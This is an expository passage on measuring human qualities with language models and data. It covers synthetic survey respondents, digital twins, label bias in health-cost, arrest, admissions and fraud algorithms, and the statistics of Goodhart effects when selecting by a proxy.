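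distance² = (difference in ideas)² + (difference in topic)²

If one paper differs from earlier work by 1 unit in ideas and 3 in topic, its squared distance is 10. A more original paper that differs by 2 units in ideas and 1 in topic has a squared distance of only 5. The less original paper looks more novel because it uses the vocabulary of another field.

Real embeddings usually mix the axes. Li and colleagues adapt a known proof to show that, under standard assumptions, a model trained only to reproduce text could rotate its axes so that each one combines ideas with topic, and still fit the text exactly as well. The text alone therefore can't identify the axis for novelty. They argue that a larger model doesn't solve this, because a richer embedding also contains more of the topic and style.

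They propose a validation protocol with three phases. Researchers start by defining the construct, listing what might be confused with it, and asking experts to judge clear and borderline examples. They then design a measure that reduces the confusion. One way is to have a language model rewrite each text so that it keeps the topic but loses the quality of interest, and then to subtract:

corrected score = score of the original − score of the neutral rewrite

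How well this works depends on the quality of the rewriting, because if the rewrite also makes the text shorter or more formal, the difference will include the effects of those changes.

In the last phase, researchers report whether the score stays about the same after small changes in method, such as a switch to a similar embedding model, and whether topic and style can account for it. Where possible, they also check whether it agrees with an independent measure, separates groups known to differ, and predicts the outcomes it should. Li and colleagues looked for such evidence in 17 influential papers on measuring social qualities from text. Eleven gave good evidence that their measure was stable, but only one rigorously showed agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out topic and style as explanations. Here too, researchers checked reliability and neglected validity, though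 Li and colleagues could count only the checks that the papers reported.

Li and colleagues also tried parts of the protocol on a score for gratitude in short comments. The score was stable, but features they called "topic" could account for 78% of its variance. They built those features from the words in the comments, presumably including "thanks", so some of what looks like contamination by topic may be gratitude itself. The protocol depends on researchers being able to distinguish the construct from the topic, and for many human qualities people will disagree about how to do that.

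A model can agree with human judges without detecting the quality they are judging. Suppose a model marks posts that describe money troubles and agrees with human coders on 95 of 100 posts. If most of the relevant posts came from a forum about debt, the model may have learned to recognise the forum's vocabulary. It would then miss a nurse who writes on a gardening forum about skipping meals. One test is to change one thing at a time, such as moving the nurse's sentence into a post on the debt forum, and check whether the code changes.

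### A model built for measurement

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model that researchers at Peking University trained specifically to measure people. Released in November 2026, Chiron scores 109 constructs, from extraversion to life satisfaction, using questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts.

Chiron does not write its score out in words. As a language model reads, it builds up an internal list of numbers that represents the text so far. Chiron takes this list at the end of a person's records and subtracts the average list for all people, which removes much of what reflects only length or format. A separate component, the measurement head, has learned one direction for each construct. The score depends on the angle between that direction and what remains of the person's list:

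score = a × cos(angle) + b

where a and b put the score on the construct's usual scale. If a is 0.8, b is 0.1 and the angle is 60°, the score is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The measurement head learned its directions partly from people who had both written something and filled in a questionnaire. Such data exist for only a few of the 109 constructs, so Ye and colleagues covered the rest with simulated questionnaires and stories written by a language model. A model judged which of two stories showed more of a quality, 500,000 times. For some constructs, Chiron has therefore partly learned from another model's judgments of the quality, and its agreement with people on extraversion does not guarantee agreement on those constructs.

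Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model from which they had built it:

| Test | Chiron | The four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with self-reports, nine constructs | 0.390 | 0.320 to 0.353 |
| Spread of personality scores, compared with self-reports | 57% | 38% to 52% |
| Average change in score when the evidence comes in reverse order | 0.027 | 0.043 to 0.114 |
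| Average error in the size of an experimental effect | 0.22 | 0.80 to 3.90 |

The second row concerns *compressed scores*. General models tend to place everyone near the middle, which would make a population look more uniform than it is. But some compression is correct when estimating individuals' scores. If scores correlate with self-reports at 0.39, the estimates with the smallest squared error have only 39% of the self-reports' spread, because the best guess stays near the average when the evidence is weak. Researchers need the full spread to measure how unequal wellbeing is, but not to make the best guess about a single person.

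Compression also explains the last row. Researchers often express the effect of an experiment as

d = difference between the groups' averages / spread within the groups

Suppose a message raises people's trust by half a point and their trust scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the effect size d is 0.5. If simulated people shift by the same half a point but their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.25, d is 2. The three leading models made larger errors of this kind than the Qwen model. Ye and colleagues blame the training that teaches chat models to give answers people approve of, although their comparison does not separate that training from other differences between the models.

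Chiron did worse on one measure, how well a model finds the significant effects that human studies found. The general models found 29 to 31 of them and Chiron found 20. But the general models predicted a significant effect for almost every comparison. They correctly identified between 2 and 5 of the comparisons where the human studies had found no effect, and Chiron identified 14.

### What a correlation of 0.39 permits

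Chiron's scores account for about 15% of the variance in self-reports. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher score will also have the higher self-report about 63% of the time, compared with 60% to 61% for the other models. About 37% of the people with scores in the top half have self-reports in the bottom half. Facebook likes predicted extraversion about equally well in 2013, though the tests covered different people and qualities. Ye and colleagues say that nobody should use Chiron for high-stakes automated decisions in hiring, credit, insurance or clinical diagnosis, and these figures support that advice.

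A correlation of 0.39 can be enough for research on groups. If self-reported resilience correlates at 0.5 with staying in a job, Chiron's scores should correlate with staying at about 0.2, as long as the errors in those scores are unrelated to staying. A study would need about 200 people to detect this reliably, compared with about 30 using self-reports. Researchers who already have essays from 50,000 people, but no questionnaires, can easily meet that requirement.

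The condition rules out differential error. If Chiron tends to score people as less resilient when they write in a second language, a comparison of migrants and natives will be wrong. The flattened countries in the World Values Survey study show that language models can make such errors. Researchers who have self-reports for part of the sample can use them to correct the model's scores statistically.

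### Surveys without respondents

A model that can estimate one answer can also simulate a whole survey. A researcher describes a thousand people who together match the population, asks the model to answer as each of them, and adds up the results. This costs little and takes minutes.

Simulated respondents tend to be accurate on questions that pollsters already ask often, where they are least needed. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a system tested by the survey company Verasight came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Presidential approval is polled constantly, so a model can give roughly the right figure from its training data. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the typical error (6.8 points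 against 6.7), as one would expect if the error is systematic.

Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Pew Research Center reached a similar one. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. By contrast, Ye and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which simulations only weakly captured differences in people's preferences between countries.

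Election results can be used to check simulated respondents without relying on another survey. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data for 14 races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls on the same day missed it by 6.4. This 1.9-point gap is smaller than some critics might expect. But much of the information a model can draw on about an election comes from people who write about it, including pollsters. If synthetic polls replaced real ones, later models would have less of this information.

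If a synthetic survey gives the same results when repeated, that is evidence of its reliability but not its validity. Steffen Jahn and colleagues surveyed real people about plant-based meat alternatives in three successive weeks and generated 21 synthetic versions of the survey with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a research consortium's blog post (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's.

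### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular person. The developer gives a model a long record of the person's answers or interviews and asks it how the person would respond to something new. Early results were encouraging. In one study, twins of over 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews, matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again.

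In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test with digital twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin was based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Most of the analysis used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

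| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins' accuracy of about 0.75 is not far above the 0.63 that random answers score. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to age, income, party and similar facts made almost no difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which reflects how well the twins rank people. Even so, given two people chosen at random, the full twins would identify the one with the higher answer about 56% of the time, and the demographic versions about 55%.

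The two measures can diverge because a twin may get the order right and the level wrong. Suppose one person rates their lack of control at 2 and another at 4. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. So is a model that answers 3 and 5, but it correctly shows who feels less in control. Correlations can also mislead. The interview study calculated them across questions for each person, and they came out much higher. One reason may be that almost everyone agrees more with certain statements than with others, so a twin can do well on that measure without capturing anything specific to its subject.

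Peng and colleagues found that the language-model twins varied less than the people they simulated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They answered factual questions correctly when their human counterparts did not, and their answers were more favorable to hiring by algorithm. Switching to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek did not help much, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may be out of date, but more capable models would not necessarily be better at reproducing people's mistakes.

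Interviews may help models predict people's views more than questionnaires do, but only to a limited extent. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test in which models read interviews with 54 people and predicted their views on healthcare, public surveillance and housing. An interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new scenarios from 40% to 63%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 69%, while people repeated their own answers 86% of the time two weeks later. Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy, and one model did slightly worse with them. On healthcare, GPT-4o was good at predicting the direction of opinion changes (89%) but poor at predicting whether an opinion would change at all (49%).

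### Piloting a study on simulated people

The best case for simulated respondents is that they can help researchers decide what to ask real ones. A health agency with twenty possible messages about vaccination and enough money to test four could try all twenty on a model, then test the four that look most promising with real people. If the model is wrong, the agency will probably waste some of its budget, but it won't publish a false result.

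This use requires only that the model rank the messages fairly well. In Ye and colleagues' tests on 15 studies that Chiron was not trained on, its effects correlated with the human effects at 0.87 and went in the right direction 90% of the time. The other models had correlations of 0.54 to 0.70 and went in the right direction about 80% of the time. A ranking of that quality could easily beat choosing four messages at random.

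Other decisions also depend on the size of the effect. If the true d is 0.5, an experiment needs about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If an agency relied on a simulated d of 2, it would recruit about six people per group and most likely miss the effect.

Piloting is also least reliable for the most original ideas. Peng and colleagues tested the twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but not in a new one. A researcher who dropped every idea that failed on simulated people might therefore keep mostly the ones that earlier studies had tested.

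## How a proxy becomes the label an AI system learns

A researcher who pilots a study on simulated people can still check the result on real people. But institutions that train models on their own records often act on the predictions directly, and the patients, defendants or applicants may never learn which proxy the developers chose.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will need the most care next year. Its records show patients' bills but not their need for care, so a developer makes next year's bill the label and trains a model to predict it from this year's records. The developer then tests the model by comparing predicted and actual bills for patients left out of the training data.

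Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate the *measurement* step, in which the developer lets the bill stand for need, from the *prediction* step, in which the model learns to predict the bill. If need and bills are on a common scale, then for any patient

prediction − need = (prediction − bill) + (bill − need)

Training shrinks the first bracket, and the accuracy test measures what remains of it. The second bracket is the error in the label, which training doesn't reduce and the test doesn't measure. Testing on new patients doesn't help, because their bills come from the same hospital and have the same faults.

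Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child welfare tools. In this test, you imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. Any such worry is probably about the label or how people will use the prediction.

### When a more accurate model is more biased

In a hypothetical example, two groups are the same size and have the same range of needs. Each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending in group A but only $700 in group B, perhaps because people in group B live further from a clinic. The hospital offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000.

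A developer first trains a model on diagnoses alone, which show a patient's need but not their group. The model's best prediction is the two groups' average bill, $850 per unit of need. The developer then adds past spending, which shows how much care each patient tends to get for a given illness. The model can now predict every bill exactly.

| | Diagnoses only | Diagnoses and past spending |
|---|---|---|
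| Error in predicted cost for a patient with a need of 10 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Need required for help, group A | 9.4 | 8 |
| Need required for help, group B | 9.4 | 11.4 |

The second model is perfect by the usual test, but it offers help to people in group A when their need reaches 8 and to people in group B only when it reaches about 11.4 (8/0.7). If needs in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 16, 50% of group A and 29% of group B are offered help. The first model treated the groups alike only because it was too crude to pick up the difference in the label's error between them.

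Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can make predictions of the real quality less accurate overall, as well as less fair. Their example is arrest as a label for crime. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, so the two arrests suggest about 4 offences. The other lives where the rate is one in five, which suggests about 10. Suppose also that the average person in either neighbourhood commits 4 offences over the same period, and that people's offence counts tend to move halfway back to that average in the next period. The first person should then commit 4 more offences and the second 7. But the first person should have more *arrests*, with an expected 2 (4 × 0.5) compared with 1.4 for the second (7 × 0.2).

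A model that uses only past arrests would give these two people the same score. If the developer adds their neighbourhoods, the model will predict arrests better but rank the person who will commit fewer offences as the greater risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model predicts the true outcome better without a piece of information that, among otherwise similar people, is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice to include all available information is sound.

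A developer can't check the relationship with the true outcome if nobody has recorded that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate future offending for 25,918 real felony cases. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about where people offend and hurt under others, and they could not tell from the arrest data which assumptions were right.

### The health-cost algorithm

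The best-documented case of label bias concerns a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how it worked at a large academic hospital. The hospital's programme gave patients with complex needs a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider whether the programme would help.

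The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Cost was a reasonable label in several ways. Sicker patients generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer also said that cost figures are available in many datasets and need no cleaning. The rest of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

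Outside researchers usually can't see what a commercial algorithm predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues had one algorithm's inputs, its scores and the costs it was meant to predict, and could link these to patients' diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. This let them check the same scores against both cost and health for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Black patients with the median risk score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the figures were also close at the top of the scale. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

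This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including problems with transport and time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. Comparing only average costs would have hidden this gap, because Black patients at the hospital were sicker and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

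To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That estimate measures need by the number of chronic conditions, which is another proxy. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the count could still understate the needs of Black patients. On the other hand, the simulation used conditions recorded in the year the algorithm was predicting, information no hospital could have had when it chose its patients.

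A more realistic test is to train new models on different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three in the same way and looked at the top 3% of patients that each one picked out:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
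| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. Yet a developer could have defended any of the labels, and the models' predictions were so highly correlated that one might call the labels nearly interchangeable, like Lazarsfeld's two indices of eminence.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with one that combined cost and health, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Boeschoten and colleagues' adjustment for race, which kept cost as the label, had achieved far less.

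### What has changed since 2019

The first official reaction came within days. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that New York regulators had told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to show there was no problem or stop using it. The company defended the product. Other companies, including Milliman (2020), began to check their own models. Milliman acknowledged that bias could arise when an algorithm predicts costs from past experience and an insurer uses the predictions to choose patients for care.

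A 2024 US federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids the healthcare organisations it covers from discriminating through software that supports decisions about patients. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or some other characteristics. A court later struck down the parts of the wider 2024 rule about gender identity, but other parts still stand, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* (2026).

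The duty to look for risky tools is not well suited to label bias because it concerns a model's inputs. A hospital would have had to identify the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, but could have examined both inputs carefully without asking what the algorithm predicted. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a metric that developers can use to choose between labels and spot bad ones before they build a system. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but not when it was active chronic conditions.

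*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it is reliable and well measured, and that the real objection is ethical. This seems only partly right. Cost would probably have passed a check of its overall correlation with illness. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by doing a fairly conventional check, a comparison with another indicator of need, separately for each group.

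### Arrests as a label for crime

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending learn from arrests or convictions. American courts have used COMPAS, one of the best known of these tools, to inform decisions about defendants. Jacobs and Wallach note that its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants in a Florida county whom police did not arrest again, it had classed a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Researchers later proved that a tool generally cannot meet both standards of fairness if the groups are rearrested at different rates. The dispute led to a large technical literature,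 much of which treated arrests as though they were crimes.

People who validate these tools often prefer to use arrests for *violent* crime, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this idea with police records of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest:

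| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Much of the racial gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. If each area had 1,000 assaults and its police arrested Black and white offenders at the same rate, the combined arrest rate would still be 48% for white offenders and 37% for Black offenders.

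A model trained on such data would underestimate the risk of reoffending in Memphis. Someone who commits another assault that police hear about is about half as likely to be labeled a "reoffender" there as in Nashville. The model would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

Critics of such tools usually describe the opposite bias. But police have much more discretion over drug and traffic offences, and there the evidence mostly supports the critics. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Arrests could therefore overstate a group's share of drug crime and understate its share of assaults in the same dataset.

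No simple correction seems possible. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the details of each incident, the remaining link between race and arrest changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they included. The low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders might reflect less police effort for Black victims, less willingness to help the police, or different record-keeping. The data also leave out unreported crimes. In a national survey, victims said police heard about only two in five violent crimes in 2019.

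### Past decisions as a label for merit

Employers and universities want to know who would do well if accepted, but their records mostly show whom they accepted. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes two systems that developers trained on past acceptance decisions. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applicants from women's colleges, and an admissions program at St George's medical school in London learned to screen out women and members of racial minorities.

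A label taken from past human decisions records the opinion of the people whose judgement the system is supposed to improve. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to medical school, and 40 in each group would make good doctors. An admissions panel accepts all 40 suitable men but only 20 of the suitable women. The other 20 women are labelled unsuitable in the training data. A model that predicts the panel's decisions with 100% accuracy will reject women like them, and will show no errors when tested against further decisions by the same panel.

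Later performance would be a better label than the original decisions, but it exists only for people who got in. Supervisors' ratings may also reflect the same prejudices as those decisions.

### Inaccurate claims as a label for fraud

Fraud is hard to record because it depends on what someone intended. Coston describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to find fraudulent benefit claims, using any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud. This put honest mistakes in the same category as deliberate lies. Investigations later found that the algorithm's error rates differed between groups, including by age and disability.

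A label that marks every incorrect claim, whether fraudulent or mistaken, can make one group look riskier than another even when both commit fraud at the same rate. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent. People in the first group have simple circumstances and make 20 honest mistakes. People in the second have health conditions that change from month to month, which complicates their forms, and they make 70. The label marks 3% of claims in the first group and 8% in the second, so a model that predicts the label accurately will rate the second group as nearly three times as risky.

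A department that wants to correct wrong payments needs to find inaccurate claims, whatever caused them, and a model trained on inaccuracies could help it decide which forms to check. The model is misused when officials treat a high score as a reason to suspect someone of dishonesty, or stop their payments during an investigation.

### Five sources of label bias

In all of these cases, the label differs from the quality that people care about. Guerdan and colleagues call this *outcome measurement error* and distinguish it from four other problems that arise when past decisions affected the outcomes in the training data. They draw each situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram includes the facts available to the model, any facts that only the human decision-maker knew, the decision, the true outcome and the label.

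*Intervention effects* arise because a decision can change the outcome. Suppose some pupils would have a 60% chance of failing an exam without tutoring and a 20% chance with it. If their school has always tutored them, a model trained on its records will estimate their risk of failing at 20%. The school might then conclude that they don't need tutoring.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only after certain decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants it, and a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

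*Selection bias* makes this worse when past decisions favoured some kinds of people. If judges rarely released young men with no fixed address, the training data will contain few of them. The model's predictions for this group will then depend on a handful of cases, or on people who differ from them.

*Confounding* occurs when a decision-maker acts on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. For example, a judge might have 100 defendants with identical files and release only the 50 who have a relative in court offering them a place to stay. If 10% of those released reoffend, a model whose only inputs are the files will predict a 10% risk for all 100, even though the true risk for the other 50 might be 30%.

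Missing outcomes and mismeasured outcomes call for different remedies. A better measure of reoffending would not show what detained defendants would have done if released, and an estimate of their behavior would still be wrong if it counted arrests as crimes. Guerdan and colleagues found that several published methods for combining human and machine decisions assume that the label and the true outcome are the same.

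The danger is smaller when a prediction doesn't change the thing it predicts. If a model estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph, for example, only measurement error remains. Many laboratory studies of how people work with AI use tasks like this, so their results may not carry over to bail decisions or medical care, where all five problems can occur together.

### Annotation as measurement

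When records contain no suitable label, developers often pay annotators to label examples, such as by deciding whether each of 10,000 comments is offensive. Each label depends on the annotator and the circumstances as well as the comment, so the labels are closer to survey answers than to "ground truth", the term developers often use for them.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt the measurement models of psychology to this work. In the simplest version, each example has one correct label, and three things affect whether an annotator gives it:

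tendency to label correctly = baseline for the example + difficulty of the example + habits of the annotator + circumstances at the time

The label an annotator gives can depend on the example, the annotator's habits and the circumstances. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult because the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Habits such as strictness, and a lack of expertise, persist from one example to the next. Tiredness and noise can lead the same annotator to give different labels on different days.

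Many human qualities may have no single correct label. Two people can understand "You're being ridiculous" equally well and consistently disagree about whether it is offensive. Chew and colleagues therefore add a fourth component for an annotator's own interpretation of an example. In this version, a label is an error only if it differs from the annotator's own considered view.

They tested both versions on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their reasons. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

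When the standard was the group's consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for others. For a typical annotator, that means an error rate of about 35% instead of 6%. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because Chew and colleagues used the annotators' own labelling patterns to identify the ambiguous pairs. When the standard was each annotator's own later judgement, the differences between examples almost disappeared and those between annotators became much larger. An annotator one standard deviation worse than average would reject about 21% of their own earlier labels, compared with 7% for a typical one. That estimate is very rough because there were only four annotators.

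Dataset builders commonly hire several annotators and take a majority vote on each label. Voting removes much of the error from tiredness and carelessness, but it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share. It also hides real disagreement. Suppose six hearing annotators consider a joke about deaf people harmless, while four deaf annotators find it offensive. The majority label is "not offensive", and a model that gives the same answer will score as correct even though it matches only the hearing annotators' opinion.

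Collecting more labels per example can help a developer see why annotators disagree. If they all struggle with the same examples, clearer instructions might help. If certain annotators consistently disagree with others, the developer has to decide whose judgement the model should predict, however much data they collect.

### Whether an imperfect label can beat human judgement

Defenders of these systems point out that the alternative is usually a person, who also relies on proxies. A doctor may judge need by how forcefully a patient complains, and a judge may assess risk by a defendant's clothes. "It's worth remembering that humans are biased, too," Obermeyer told Scientific American. Many studies have also found that simple statistical rules predicted outcomes better than experts did.

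The health-cost study offers some support for this defence. The hospital's programme enrolled 1.3% of the cases in the data, after doctors had seen the algorithm's scores and other information. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with the groups of the same size that two of their new models would have chosen:

| How patients are chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who were Black |
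|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Choosing patients by predicted cost would have enrolled sicker patients than the actual decisions did, even though cost is a biased label, but slightly fewer Black patients. Choosing by predicted chronic conditions would have enrolled sicker patients and more Black patients than either method, so the hospital's best option was to change the label from cost to chronic conditions.

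The comparison is not quite fair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. The doctors also had help, but they don't seem to have corrected much of the algorithm's bias. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

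Most comparisons between people and models are weaker than this one because they score both against the label. That favours the model, which learned to predict the label, over people who may be trying to judge something else. In the example of two groups with different spending, suppose a nurse judges without error who has a need of at least 8. Scored against bills of at least $8,000, the nurse would be marked wrong on 21% of group B and have an overall accuracy of 89%, while the cost model would score 100%.

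A convincing comparison of doctors and a model would need to test both against a measure closer to the real quality than the proxy label, at least for a sample of people. For example, a hospital could give a thorough medical examination to 500 randomly chosen patients, whatever their scores, and check whether the doctors' earlier judgments or the model's scores had better identified the sickest. The hospital would also need to report results separately for groups whose labels might have different errors.

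For bail and hiring, researchers also need outcomes for people whom the human decision-makers would have rejected. One approach uses differences between judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the lenient judges' records show what happens to some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. But these records contain arrests, so a study could show that a model would let judges release more people with no increase in arrests without showing whether crime would increase.

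## What happens when a system is optimised for a proxy

Engineers build some systems to predict a number, such as a patient's medical bill, and others to increase one. Social media companies rank posts to get more clicks and replies, and AI developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. A number that was a good sign of what helps people can become a poor one once someone tries to increase it, even if nobody cheats.

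### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a news site wants to promote the articles that benefit readers most, and uses the time people spend reading each article as a proxy. Put both on a common scale, so that

reading-time score = benefit + error

Let benefit and error be independent and follow bell curves, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An article that scores 4 then has an expected benefit of only 2. Benefit and error have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to have supplied the larger part of the 4, and on average each supplies half. More generally,

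expected benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect "regressional Goodhart" and gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests. The site can correct its expectations by halving every score, but the articles would stay in the same order, so it would still promote the same ones.

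Under these assumptions, choosing by the proxy still benefits readers. The top scorer among ten articles has, on average, a score of about 2.2 and a benefit of 1.1. The top scorer among a thousand has a score of about 4.6 and a benefit of 2.3. Choosing from the larger pool roughly doubles both the benefit and the gap between score and benefit.

### Occasional large errors

The result depends heavily on how often the proxy is badly wrong. Suppose 1 article in 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because many readers left the page open overnight or a fault cut the log short.

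| Article's score | Expected benefit, ordinary errors only | Expected benefit, 1% of articles with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Up to a score of 4, the large errors hardly matter. But very few articles reach 6 through benefit and ordinary luck, so about nine in ten of those with that score have a large error. An editor who promoted only articles scoring about 6 would do worse than one who promoted those scoring 4. Someone who checked the scores of ordinary articles would see little sign of this.

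Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The mixture in the table only imitates a heavy tail, and at far higher scores the expected benefit would slowly rise again. With errors that are truly heavy-tailed, it need not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if such errors are independent of the quality, and the quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

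expected quality, given a proxy of at least t → average quality, as t increases

In other words, extremely strict selection achieves no more than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the quality's, the proxy and the quality are negatively correlated among the highest scorers.

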